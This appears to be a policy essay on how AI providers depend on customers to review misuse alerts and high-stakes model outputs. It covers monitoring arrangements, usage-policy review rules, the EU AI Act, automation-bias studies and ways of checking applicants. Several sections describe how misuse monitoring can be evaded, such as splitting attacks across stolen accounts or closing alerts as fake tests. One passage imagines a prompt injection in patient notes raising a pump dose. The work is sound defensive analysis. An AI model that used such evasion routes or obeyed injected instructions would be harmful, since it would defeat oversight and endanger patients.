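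The November 2026 terms in Anthropic's *Covered Models* let eligible customers use the Fable models with zero data retention in their own internal business applications while they wait for the new system. For these customers, Anthropic gave up, at least temporarily, the stored record it had called essential in August. Its real-time classifiers and enforcement systems still apply, and it may withdraw the arrangement for misuse or other reasons.

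The temporary exemption covers only the Fable models. Security organisations that use Mythos must therefore accept 30-day retention or adopt Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, unless Anthropic expressly authorises another arrangement.

### One alert under three arrangements

Suppose a thief steals an API key from the hospital group and spends a week using the model to plan an attack on another hospital. No single request is alarming, but on the fifth day an automated system connects the requests and flags them. What happens next depends on the arrangement the hospital group has chosen.

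| | Anthropic's 30-day retention | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, with zero data retention | Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the stored text is | With Anthropic, or in the cloud provider's environment on Amazon Bedrock and Google's agent platform | In storage the customer controls | In the customer's own cloud account, if it chooses this option |
| Encryption keys | Eligible customers can add their own | Customer can hold its own | Customer can hold its own |
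| Who receives the alert | Anthropic | Customer gets the full alert; OpenAI gets its category and severity | Customer |
| Whose staff investigate | Anthropic's approved reviewers | The customer's | The customer's, if it chooses fully automated review on Anthropic's side |
| Who can act on the alert | Anthropic | OpenAI and the customer | The customer |

With 30-day retention, Anthropic normally deletes the text after 30 days, though it may keep flagged material for longer. A reviewer from a small approved group at Anthropic can open the flagged conversations, and a log that the reviewer cannot alter records each access. The reviewer can read the thief's questions in order, but may not know whether the hospital group has hired somebody to test its defences that week.

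Under Private Safety Processing, the system encrypts the prompts and answers that a classifier flags, along with a sample of others. It writes them to the hospital group's storage, where they expire after 30 days. OpenAI keeps an index and a reference to each record's location, but no copy. If the customer manages its own keys, OpenAI's key alone cannot decrypt the record, according to Convective. OpenAI's staff might learn only that the account has triggered a severe alert about cyberattacks, and they can suspend the account on that basis. The hospital group can investigate using its own systems and, if it appeals, decide which material to send OpenAI.

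These privacy terms have one exception. US law requires OpenAI to report apparent child sexual abuse material, so even under zero data retention it keeps images flagged as such for manual review.

With Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, automated systems analyse a moving window of the hospital group's traffic for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and for signs of stolen credentials. When they find a suspicious pattern, they create a "Safety Case" for the customer's security team, which can feed it into its existing software for tracking security events. Pogorelec explains that the case contains no prompts or responses, so a reviewer has to look up the underlying activity separately. On Amazon Bedrock and Google-managed deployments, the cloud company runs the monitoring and the data never leaves that company's environment.

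Anthropic says in its announcement that the flags go directly to the customer "and their people take it from there". It does not say whether it also receives a signal that would let it suspend the account. OpenAI says explicitly that it receives such a signal, so it can still stop the thief if the hospital group's security team is away when the alert comes in. Under Anthropic's announced procedure, the hospital group has to act, although a real-time classifier might block a later request that is dangerous by itself.

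### What providers require of the customer's reviewers

Help Net Security wrote that for a regulated firm, "the alert queue is now yours to staff". In its September announcement, Anthropic sets no minimum number of reviewers and no deadline for opening an alert, and doesn't require customers to report what they found or did. OpenAI likewise says in its August announcement that customers can investigate, but not that they must, and lets them decide whether to share evidence.

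According to Convective, OpenAI requires customers to set their storage rules so that nothing deletes the encrypted records before the 30 days are up. A hospital group could meet this requirement in full without ever reading an alert.

Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, argued in August that zero data retention moves the burden of investigation without removing it, as quoted in *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) from the Chinese trade publication CBINEWS. He considered OpenAI's design entirely feasible and thought the difficulty lay in verification.

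Anthropic could fairly easily require a customer to show that it has replacements for Anthropic's reviewers before switching them off, though the announcement contains no such requirement. Customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review are separate options, so a firm without its own security team could keep its data in its own cloud and still leave alerts to Anthropic's reviewers. A provider could also ask customers to report each month how many alerts they received, how long each one waited and how many led to a suspension. The figures would contain no information about patients or clients, but the provider could use them to spot a customer that had stopped reviewing.

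### How many reviewers a large customer needs

This example uses assumed figures, not measurements from any provider, to show how much review work the customer may be taking on. Suppose a large company sends 2 million requests a day, and the monitoring system flags 200 of them. If a reviewer needs 12 minutes for each flag, the work takes 200 × 12 = 2,400 minutes, or 40 hours a day. If each reviewer has 6 productive hours a day, the company needs about 7 reviewers (40 ÷ 6 ≈ 6.7).

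That staffing covers one shift on working days. If flags arrive seven days a week and each reviewer works five, the company needs about 10 people, plus cover for holidays and sickness. The company also needs someone available at night if it wants to stop a thief before morning.

Now suppose that 2 of the 2 million requests are real misuse and the system catches 90% of them. On average it flags 1.8 real cases a day, which is 1.8 ÷ 200 = 0.9% of the flags, or about one in 111. On these assumptions, the system wrongly flags only about one harmless request in 10,000, but harmless requests are so much more common than misuse that they still account for nearly all the flags. Even if its developers halved the false alarms without missing any more misuse, fewer than 2% of the flags would be for real misuse.

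Each of the seven reviewers handles about 29 flags a day and sees a real case of misuse roughly every four working days. A reviewer who dismissed every flag unread would be right more than 99% of the time. Reviewers are therefore likely to expect the next flag to be harmless and to look for the quickest explanation that lets them close it. Skilled attackers will often include a plausible explanation in their requests.

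Inattentive reviewers weaken the protection. If the software flags 90% of the misuse and reviewers recognise 70% of those cases, the whole process catches only 63% (0.9 × 0.7). Management may not notice the loss, because the records show both missed cases and false alarms as closed flags.

The company also faces pressure to save money. If reviewers spend 4 minutes on each flag instead of 12, it can manage with 3 people instead of 7 and still clear the queue every evening. A provider that asked only whether alerts were reviewed could not tell the two teams apart, because both could truthfully say yes.

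The calculation counts individual requests, whereas the new monitoring looks for patterns and may combine many requests into one alert. Reviewers would then have fewer alerts, but each would take longer because they would have to reconstruct several days of activity. Better grouping could also raise the share of alerts that involve real misuse. Customers will need figures from actual use to know how many reviewers to hire.

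### Reviewing one's own organisation

The customer's own staff have advantages as reviewers. Anthropic reports that many of its customers work under rules about who may see privileged legal material, non-public financial information or drug-safety reports, and that their teams already have the training and clearance to handle such material. They can also quickly check whether a suspicious request was part of a scheduled security test.

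This arrangement seems better for stolen credentials. The hospital group is a victim of the theft and has a strong reason to stop it, and it can quickly find out that the employee whose key was used to send the requests was on leave. The main danger is that nobody looks at the alert in time.

An employee who misuses a legitimate account is a harder case. The employer wants to know about the misuse but may prefer to handle it quietly, especially if the victims are outside the company. A hospital group that discovers one of its testers attacking another hospital faces embarrassment and possibly a lawsuit if it tells anyone. Unless the customer has a duty to report misuse, the provider may never learn that its model was used in the attack. In that case it can't use the incident to improve its safeguards or warn other customers.

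In-house reviewers also see only their own organisation's alerts. An attacker with stolen accounts at five companies could split the work so that each security team sees only a fifth of it. A provider or cloud company that received signals from all five would be more likely to notice the connection. OpenAI gets at least the category and severity of each alert, which may be enough to prompt a closer look.

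Self-review is weakest when the organisation itself is responsible for the misuse. If the head of a security firm tells staff to break into a competitor's network, the alert goes to the head's own employees, and in a firm of nine it may go to the person carrying out the break-in. They can close the alert as an authorised test. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards was designed with large banks, which have internal auditors and outside supervisors who might uncover such a deception, but a small firm may have neither.

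OpenAI's signal gives some protection because OpenAI can act on it without the customer's agreement. But the signal contains little information. A genuine penetration test and a criminal intrusion could produce the same category and severity, and OpenAI's staff cannot read the text to tell them apart. If they suspend the account, the customer can appeal with only the records that support its story, and OpenAI then has to decide whether to believe it.

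## Qualified human review as a condition of high-stakes use

Most companies that build on a language model never apply to a trusted-access programme, but they accept the provider's usage policy when they open an account. The policy requires a person to review the model's output before it is used if it could cause someone to lose a job, a loan or a treatment. Nobody checks beforehand that the company has the capacity to do this. The reviewer judges advice about an applicant or a patient, which is different work from investigating a misuse alert. Anthropic calls committed partners "a second line of defense" in its help page for developers, *I'm planning to launch a product using Claude*, because its own safety features can fail.

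### Anthropic's requirements from 12 November 2026

The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which took effect on 12 November 2026, has unusually detailed rules on human review. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) announced it five weeks earlier. The policy binds everyone who sends input to Claude, including customers of cloud platforms and end users of products built on the model.

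The rules apply to recommendations in 11 areas: law, medicine, finance, credit, insurance, housing, employment, education and credentials, access to healthcare, public benefits, and legal status and adjudication. Anthropic defines each area by particular decisions. Employment, for example, includes screening, ranking, advancing or rejecting candidates, setting pay, and disciplining staff. Access to healthcare includes setting priority on a waiting list, so the rules cover the hospital group's referral tool.

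A qualified person must "meaningfully review" such a recommendation before anyone delivers it as advice or uses it to carry out a decision. The reviewer must have the authority to change it, the training or experience to evaluate the output in that field, and a licence if the law requires one for the underlying activity. A nurse with years of triage experience could probably review the referral list, but a booking clerk could not. The reviewer remains responsible for the accuracy and appropriateness of the result. The deployer must also clearly tell whoever receives the advice or is the subject of the decision that AI helped to produce it, but doesn't have to name Claude.

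The requirement of authority is fairly easy to apply, since a reviewer whose screen offers only a "confirm" button does not meet it. "Meaningfully" is much vaguer. Anthropic sets no minimum time per case and no limit on cases per reviewer, and it does not require the deployer to record who reviewed each case.

Different rules apply when Claude controls equipment that could hurt someone and no human approves each action. A qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time. If that person intervenes, or the connection to Anthropic's services drops, the equipment must halt or stay in a safe condition. Operating limits, such as maximum speed, force or dose, must be enforced by the equipment itself or by a controller that works independently of the model's output. For example, if Claude adjusts an infusion pump and someone hides a malicious instruction in the patient's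 notes, the model might set the dose to ten times the correct amount. A pump with its own fixed maximum would not deliver that dose, even if the nurse wasn't watching. An engineer can also test that maximum before the pump goes into use.

Anthropic lets deployers skip human review for some decisions that are wholly favourable to the person concerned, if the law permits. Without review, they can pay an insurance claim, approve coverage for care that a clinician has ordered, grant eligibility for a healthcare service, or grant or continue a public benefit. A partial payment or an approval with conditions does not count as wholly favourable. The exception makes sense because a mistaken approval mainly costs the organisation that pays, while a mistaken refusal hurts the applicant. It would work badly where people compete for places, because when the referral tool moves one patient up the list,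 others move down. Anthropic doesn't include waiting lists or hiring in the exception.

The exclusions leave a larger gap because Anthropic exempts internal summaries and analysis that are not the final recommendation. An employer could therefore have Claude condense each CV to five lines and let a recruiter decide from those. If a summary leaves out a relevant qualification, the recruiter may reject a good candidate without having a recommendation from Claude to question.

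### From banning automated decisions to requiring review

Anthropic was stricter on some of these uses in 2023. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023), effective 15 September, prohibited businesses from using its models to make automated decisions about employment, housing or eligibility for financial products. The policy separately required businesses that gave consumers legal, medical or financial advice to have a qualified professional review that advice.

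By the 15 September 2025 version of its policy, Anthropic treated employment as a high-risk use that was allowed with human oversight. ConductAtlas' *High-Risk Use Case Operator Safeguard Requirements* preserves the wording in a capture from March 2026. A "qualified professional in that field" had to review advice or subjective decisions directly affecting individuals or consumers before the deployer finalised them. But Neowin's *Anthropic updates policy to tackle new agentic AI risks* reported that the high-risk requirements applied only to consumer-facing outputs. This left it unclear whether the requirements covered employers, because job applicants are affected by a ranking but normally never see it.

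The 2026 text settles the question by covering anyone who uses Claude to make a recommendation in the listed areas. The duty to disclose has also expanded. In the 2025 version, it applied when the deployer presented the model's output directly to people. Now an employer must also inform a rejected applicant who never had contact with the model.

*Claudes neue Usage Policy* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, the duties for high-risk recommendations haven't changed and the new text only specifies when they apply. That specification may determine whether an employer that ranks applicants internally has a duty at all. Cornelißen also notes that the controls for machinery are new, and that customers and a company's own lawyers can now hold the company to the explicit wording. *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) found that the list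 no longer includes automatically generated content for publication, which needed human review under the 2025 version.

### What other providers require

OpenAI prohibits automating "high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". The current wording took effect on 20 November 2026. A year earlier, OpenAI referred to high-stakes "decisions". Its new definition also includes transactions, submissions and other steps that materially affect someone's rights, safety or access to services. The change matters for AI agents, because an agent that submits a wrong figure in a family's application for housing benefit may do serious damage even though it doesn't make the decision.

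Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) covers automated decisions that harm individual rights, and Microsoft has a code of conduct for customers of its enterprise AI services.

| Provider and date of text | Uses covered | What a person must do | Who may do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 12 November 2026 | Recommendations in 11 defined areas, apart from the exclusions and some favourable decisions | Review meaningfully, with authority to change the output | Someone with training or experience in the field, and a licence where the law requires it |
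| OpenAI, 20 November 2026 | Automated actions with a material effect on people, in areas such as employment, housing and medicine | Review | Not specified, but tools that give tailored advice requiring a licence need a licensed professional's involvement |
| Google, 17 December 2024 | Automated decisions with a material detrimental effect on individual rights in high-risk domains | Supervise | Not specified |
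| Microsoft, 1 April 2025 | Decisions or actions that may seriously affect someone's legal position, finances, job opportunities or safety | Exercise "appropriate human oversight" | Not specified |

Google's version covers only detrimental decisions, so it exempts favourable ones in every area. For systems that act with little or no human intervention, Microsoft also requires customers to give people adequate controls to monitor the system, detect anomalies and intervene, especially before sensitive or irreversible steps. Cloud platforms can add conditions too. Databricks' *OpenAI high risk use case mitigation requirements* tell customers to have a person review any code from OpenAI's models before it goes into production, which could require a lot of reading if agents write most of the code.

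As with other capacity conditions, the provider sees only the text, so it can't tell whether a recruiter reads every file or approves the whole list without reading any. Anthropic's monitoring might show that a customer was ranking thousands of applicants, which would at least give Anthropic a reason to ask who was reviewing them.

### Articles 13, 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty and divides it between an AI system's "provider" and its "deployer". The provider develops the system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. For a recruitment tool built on Claude, the provider is usually the software company that made the tool, or the employer if it built the tool itself.

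Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output, and to supply instructions covering its accuracy, limitations and human oversight measures. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

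Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system's operation and keep the logs they control for at least six months. Employers must inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

Anthropic's policy requires a human to review each recommendation, while Article 14 of the Act mainly requires oversight of the system, in proportion to its risks and autonomy. The Act requires confirmation of individual results only for remote biometric identification. Two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

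These duties do not yet apply. They were due to apply in August 2026 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment, education and credit. When the European Commission proposed a delay, Euronews (2025) gave CV analysis as an example of these uses. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* says that the amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, was published on 24 July 2026 and entered into force three days later. The new date for Annex III systems is 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. For high-risk systems in regulated products, such as machinery, the date is 2 August 2028.

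For about a year, an employer in the EU that ranks applicants with Claude has a contractual duty of review that is more specific than the AI Act duties already in force. The EU's general data-protection law already restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. A provider can only withdraw its service, whereas the AI Act will add inspections by public authorities and fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for deployers that breach Article 26.

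### Ben Green's case against relying on human oversight

All these rules assume that a person who looks at an AI's output will catch its mistakes. Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies that rely on this assumption. Some restricted decisions made solely by machine, some stressed the official's discretion to depart from the algorithm, and others required "meaningful" human input. Green reviewed the experimental evidence and concluded that people generally can't do what such policies expect. They defer to bad recommendations, and when they override an algorithm, they often make the decision worse.

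Green's second objection is that the policies let a government agency adopt a faulty or controversial algorithm and defend it by pointing to the official who has the final say. When something goes wrong, that official takes the blame instead of the agency and the vendor. Green proposes that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public should then be able to review and reject the proposal.

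Green wrote about governments, whose decisions people usually can't avoid by going elsewhere, but the objection about blame also applies quite well to private deployers. Anthropic makes the qualified person responsible for the accuracy of the result, but that person seldom chose the model or set the number of cases to review each day. The demand for evidence applies too, and no provider in the table asks a deployer to show that its reviewers catch errors.

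### Experiments with recruiters, doctors and agents

*No Thoughts Just AI*, a 2025 study, tested almost exactly the task that employers would give their reviewers. Kyra Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people to choose candidates for 16 occupations, with help from a simulated AI that in some conditions favoured applicants of a particular race. They controlled the quality of the CVs and signalled race through names and affinity-group memberships. Without AI, or with unbiased AI, participants picked candidates from all groups at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, participants favoured that group too, in up to 90% of cases. Some followed the biased advice even though they rated it as poor or unimportant.

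The participants had full authority to disagree with the AI, which evidently wasn't enough. But they were online volunteers, not professional recruiters, and nobody would hold them responsible for a bad hire.

Doctors are a harder test of Green's argument, because they have the expertise and licence that Anthropic's definition requires. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor worked through six written cases and could consult a diagnosis from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six diagnoses. This group scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9%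 for the doctors who saw the unaltered advice, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment.

The trial shows that qualified and trained reviewers still let errors through. It can't show whether the training helped, since it had no untrained group for comparison. The sample was small, and the doctors had no real patient to examine or question.

When people oversee AI agents, they often approve a plan or a step rather than advice. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, Gaole He, Gianluca Demartini and Ujwal Gadiraju (2025) had 248 people supervise an AI agent on six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying a credit card bill, in a simulated environment. The agent wrote a plan, then carried it out step by step, and the researchers varied how much people took part in each stage. Taking part helped when the plan was good and the execution needed correction. But people readily trusted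 wrong plans that seemed plausible.

Approval fatigue makes this worse over a working day. As with misuse alerts, someone who has seen fifty harmless commands tends to allow the next one without reading it. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approved 93% of the agent's permission requests. That figure alone doesn't prove the users were careless, because most of the requests may have deserved approval.

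### Time, information and real authority

The best evidence against Green's pessimism comes from *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, 2020), a study of staff at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The staff decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate, and a computer model gives them a risk score for each report. A technical fault caused the system to show some wrong scores. The staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong than when it was right, even in cases where they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

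These workers had advantages that the doctors and online volunteers lacked. They had listened to the caller and could look up the family's records, so they had independent grounds for disagreeing with the machine. Handling such calls was also their regular job. A recruiter who sees only an AI's score and its stated reasons has much less information to judge by.

Charvi Rastogi and colleagues (2022) found in *Deciding Fast and Slow* that people with more time for each decision were more likely to move away from a wrong AI prediction. In *To Trust or to Think*, Zana Buçinca, Maja Barbara Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) tested what they called cognitive forcing in an experiment with 199 people. In one version, participants had to make their own decision before they saw the AI's. In others, they had to wait for its advice or ask for it. These designs reduced overreliance more than adding an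 explanation to the AI's recommendation did, but participants liked them least, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most.

Human review can work, but it requires more than a job title and an override button. The reviewer needs information from outside the model and enough time to use it, and should preferably form an opinion before seeing the AI's. Article 26's "necessary support" could cover much of this if regulators interpret it broadly. Anthropic's "meaningfully" could too, but each deployer currently decides what the word means.

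### Two recruiters and 5,000 applications

Suppose an employer receives 5,000 applications for its graduate scheme and has Claude score and rank them. Two recruiters have ten working days to review the results, with six productive hours a day each. That gives them 120 hours in total, or about 86 seconds per application to open the file, read the CV and covering letter, compare them with the score and decide whether to change it.

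This may be long enough to confirm that someone lacks a required qualification, but hardly long enough to notice that Claude undervalued an unusual career or a foreign degree. If a careful reading takes ten minutes, reading 5,000 files would take 833 hours. The two recruiters would need about 14 weeks, or the employer would need 14 recruiters to finish on time.

The employer can legitimately reduce the load. Anthropic does not require review when the model applies a fixed rule without exercising judgement, so if 2,000 applicants lack a degree that the scheme requires, a simple filter can remove them. The recruiters then have 2.4 minutes for each of the remaining 3,000, which is still well short of ten.

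A more tempting shortcut is to read only the 200 applications that Claude ranks highest. The recruiters could spend 36 minutes on each and would probably choose well among them. But nobody would have looked at the 4,800 people the model in effect rejected, who are the ones the review is supposed to protect. The employer's case would seem weak if it argued that the recommendation is the ranked list as a whole and that the recruiters reviewed it, because Anthropic lists rejecting candidates among the covered uses and defines the disclosure duty in terms of the individual.

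A better plan would use the same 120 hours to read 720 files properly, at ten minutes each:

- the 200 that Claude ranks highest
- the 320 just below the cut-off, where a small error in the score changes the outcome
- a random 200 from the 4,480 below those, which the recruiters assess without seeing Claude's scores

Suppose the recruiters would have advanced 10 of the 200 people in the random sample. That is 5%, which suggests that Claude wrongly rejected around 224 people in the lowest group. The employer could then correct its instructions to the model and rerun the ranking before sending any rejections. If the recruiters found no mistakes in the sample, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, or 67 people, at 95% confidence.

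This plan is closer to what Green recommends because it tests whether the whole system works and gives the employer a number it can act on. It also fits the AI Act's emphasis on overseeing the system. But it appears to break Anthropic's rule, since no qualified person would look at 4,280 of the applications before the employer rejected them. If recruiters instead clicked through all 5,000 at 86 seconds each, the employer could claim to have followed the rule but would know much less about which applicants it had wrongly rejected.

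## How a provider can check what an applicant says about itself

A provider that wants to know whether a customer's reviewers are careful needs evidence beyond the customer's own account, which would read the same either way. It could ask for documents, rely on an outside auditor, check the customer's settings in the provider's own system, send an inspector or test the reviewers. The methods that examine the reviewers' work most directly usually cost the most, and AI providers have so far relied mainly on the cheaper ones.

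### Six methods, from weakest to strongest

| Method | What it can prove | What it costs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | A named person vouched for a statement | Minutes | Whether the statement is true |
| Documents | Somebody wrote a procedure or did a piece of work | Hours to assemble and read | Whether staff follow the procedure on an ordinary day |
| Outside certificate (ISO/IEC 27001, SOC 2, CREST) | An independent body examined certain controls or skills | Fees and often months of preparation for the applicant, minutes for the provider | Anything outside the certificate's scope, usually including supervision of AI |
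| Settings in the provider's own system | A technical control is on at this moment | Engineering work once, then very little per customer | Whatever people do outside the software |
| Site inspection | The staff, rooms and records exist, and the staff can explain their work | Days of skilled work per applicant | How staff behave when no inspector is there |
| Measured performance | How often reviewers catch a problem, or how fast they act | Designing a realistic test and running it many times | Whatever the test does not measure |

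The methods are ordered by how much each can reveal about supervision. For a narrow technical question, such as whether a workspace still accepts API keys, the provider can get a better answer from its own software than from an inspector.

An attestation has some value, because the provider can act against a customer that signed a false one, and a careful manager will ask colleagues before signing. But if nobody checks, people can declare almost anything. Britain and the European Union set up public registers of companies' beneficial owners, the people who really control them. The law required owners to declare themselves, but Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022), in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*, pointed out that owners didn't have to provide proof. Entries in the UK register included "Mr XXXXXX" and "Mr Jesus Christ", whose residence was listed as Heaven.

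Documents take more effort to produce, but the applicant chooses which ones to send, and the nine-person testing firm will pick its best report of the year. In the October 2026 guidance for its cyber programme, Anthropic asks for links to sources it can check independently, such as a public registry, a certification directory or the issuer's page. A LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

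Certificates let a provider rely on an outsider's assessment instead of the applicant's word. Auditors for ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security, check that an organisation assesses the risks to its information and runs controls against them. A SOC 2 Type II report covers similar controls. CREST, an industry body, accredits security-testing firms and examines individual testers.

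None of these proves that an organisation supervises AI competently. The hospital group could pass an audit of how securely it stores its model logs even if nobody ever read them, and a CREST qualification shows only a tester's technical skill. ISO/IEC 42001, a newer standard for managing AI systems, is more relevant, but Anthropic does not list it as evidence, and an auditor could approve the management system without measuring how many misuse alerts the reviewers judge correctly. A certificate is still a useful hint, because an organisation that runs its security well may be more likely to run its reviews well too. The provider should check that the certificate covers the team that will use the model, since it may apply to only one office or product.

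A provider can use its own software to check a customer's settings reliably and with little effort. If a customer exceeds Anthropic's limit of 75 or 25 users, for example, every workspace loses its cyber access until the customer is back within the limit. Because the software keeps checking, it also detects when a customer that once complied has stopped. A provider that ran the alert queue itself could record when someone opened each alert and how long they spent on it. It would lose this information if the queue moved into the customer's own systems.

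An inspector can choose one of last week's alerts at random and ask the person who closed it to explain why. The inspector can then ask the accountable manager to suspend a test account immediately. An organisation that has a written procedure but no working reviewers would struggle with both requests. Anthropic's published application steps do not include a visit. It aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and Red Team Access in two weeks. High demand was already delaying Red Team decisions in October 2026, and visits would add to the delay.

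The best evidence is a record of results. A provider might add harmless test cases to a customer's alert queue and count how many the reviewers catch. If they catch 14 out of 20, or 70%, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%. If they catch 70 out of 100, the range narrows to between 60% and 79%. This test works best for large customers, because a small firm may not receive 100 alerts in a year.

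### Screening 1,000 applicants

Some assumed figures show how much a better check could achieve. Of 1,000 applicants, 800 can supervise the model properly and 200 can't. A paper check and an inspection both pass 95% of the capable applicants. The paper check also passes 50% of the rest, or 100 applicants, while the inspection passes only 10%, or 20.

| | Paper check | Inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Capable applicants admitted | 760 | 760 |
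| Incapable applicants admitted | 100 | 20 |
| Total admitted | 860 | 780 |
| Share of those admitted who lack the capacity | 12% | 3% |
| Capable applicants turned away | 40 | 40 |

The inspection excludes an additional 80 incapable customers. If each visit takes three working days, including travel and the written report, 1,000 visits take 3,000 days. That is a year's work for about 14 inspectors, or 38 days for each additional incapable customer excluded. This much work might be reasonable for a model that writes working exploits, but not for one that summarises meetings.

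The provider could save some of the cost by visiting only the 860 applicants that pass the paper check. If the two checks make independent mistakes, the provider accepts 732 customers, only 10 of whom lack the capacity. But it turns away 78 capable applicants instead of 40.

The results depend heavily on who applies. If only half of the 1,000 applicants are capable, 34% of the customers admitted by the paper check lack the capacity, as do 10% of those admitted by inspection. Anthropic lets a rejected applicant try again after seven days, which is fair to a firm that sent the wrong document. But if all 200 incapable applicants in the original example could try three times with the same odds each time, 175 would eventually pass the paper check and 54 the inspection. Fewer should pass if the reviewer reads the earlier refusal.

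No entry check can catch capacity that an organisation loses later, for example when its trained reviewers leave. Suppose a tenth of the capable customers lose their capacity within a year. Of the 780 customers admitted by inspection, 96 would then lack it: 20 who never had it and 76 who lost it. That is 12%, the same share as among customers admitted by the paper check on the first day. The provider can find the 76 only by checking again or by monitoring customers after approval.

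### The shell-company experiment

Few gatekeepers invite outsiders to measure how many unsuitable applicants they accept. Researchers have covertly tested firms that sell shell companies. A shell company has no real business but can hold bank accounts and conceal who owns the money in them. International know-your-customer rules require sellers to identify the real owner. *Using Field Experiments in International Relations* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2013) describes a worldwide experiment on whether sellers follow these rules.

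In 2010 and 2011 the researchers sent 7,146 emails to 3,773 firms, posing as consultants who wanted to form a company. They asked what it would cost and which identity documents the firm needed, and randomly varied the supposed customer's nationality and other signs of risk. They counted a reply as compliant if the firm required government-issued photo identification, and as partly compliant if it accepted an unauthenticated copy.

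About 60% of the emails received no answer. Of the firms that replied, 22% required no identification. In the United States, which had done much to promote the rules, more than 40% required none (274 of 660 replies). Someone looking for an untraceable company would have needed to approach about 10 sellers on average in the mostly rich countries of the OECD, but more than 25 in offshore financial centres. *Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017) also reported that firms in OECD countries were significantly less compliant than those in tax havens.

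The researchers repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021 with about 5,400 emails. Governments had passed stricter laws in the meantime, but the share of emails that led to an offer without identification rose slightly, from 8.7% to 10%. The share that met with full compliance fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. Findley and colleagues warn against reading much into these differences, because the second list of firms was longer and the industry had changed. In the first round, sellers tended to comply more in jurisdictions with stricter written rules, but the rules explained only about 17% of the variation.

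The sellers also paid little attention to how risky a customer looked. Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2014) reported in *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency*, a summary for a general audience, that sellers complied less often when the customer offered to pay a premium. Mentioning international law had no significant effect.

These percentages can't be applied directly to AI, because there are thousands of shell-company sellers, many of them small and unregulated, whereas only a few companies offer the most capable models, and journalists watch them closely. The study also recorded only what sellers said they would require, and some might have asked for more before completing a sale. But asking for a passport is much easier than judging whether a hospital supervises its staff, and many sellers didn't ask for one. The effect of the premium should also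 worry providers, since their largest applicants would bring in the most revenue. A provider could measure its own record in the same way, by hiring outsiders to submit fictitious applications and publishing how many its reviewers approve.

### Covert tests of radioactive-material licensing

Licences for radioactive materials are more like capacity conditions, because applicants need secure storage, safety procedures and qualified staff. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issues these licences or authorises states to do so. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, has tested the system with fictitious companies. International guidance ranks radioactive sources by danger: a category 3 source could permanently injure someone who handled it for some hours, and a category 2 source could do so within minutes to hours.

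GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2007) describes two licence applications that GAO submitted as a test. The NRC approved one after about four weeks and posted the licence to a company that existed only on paper. Its guidance listed 12 screening criteria, but examiners who saw no reason for suspicion could skip the suggested steps. GAO withdrew the other application, to a state regulator, when the examiners said they would visit the company's office before granting a licence. The NRC suspended its licensing programme after the test and later told its own offices and the states to visit every applicant they did not know.

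GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016) reports a test of these visits. Three fictitious companies with empty leased premises applied for licences for a category 3 quantity just below the category 2 threshold. Officials visited all three, and two of the companies did not get a licence. One regulator asked detailed questions about the business and could not verify the work history of the company's radiation safety officer. Another insisted on seeing the finished premises right before the company went into business. The third official accepted the company's assurances that it would build secure storage and hire qualified staff later, and handed over the licence at the end of the visit. GAO then obtained commitments from two sellers for a combined category 2 quantity.

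The regulator that granted the licence used a longer and more detailed application form than the other two. It had also received satisfactory ratings in every area of its latest official review, whereas the one that insisted on finished premises had recently been under heightened oversight because of staffing problems. According to NRC's *Response to the 2016 GAO Audit and Investigation*, the official who granted the licence worked from essentially the same guidance as the others. The other officials differed in wanting to see the safeguards for themselves. If an inspector accepts promises, the inspection produces only another attestation and costs much more than a written one.

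One wrong approval in three visits is too little data to estimate the failure rate, which could be anywhere from about 1% to 91%. If inspectors passed a third of incapable applicants, the earlier calculation would give 67 incapable customers among 827, or 8% instead of 3%. GAO also designed its companies to fail a careful visit, so applicants who prepared better might pass more often.

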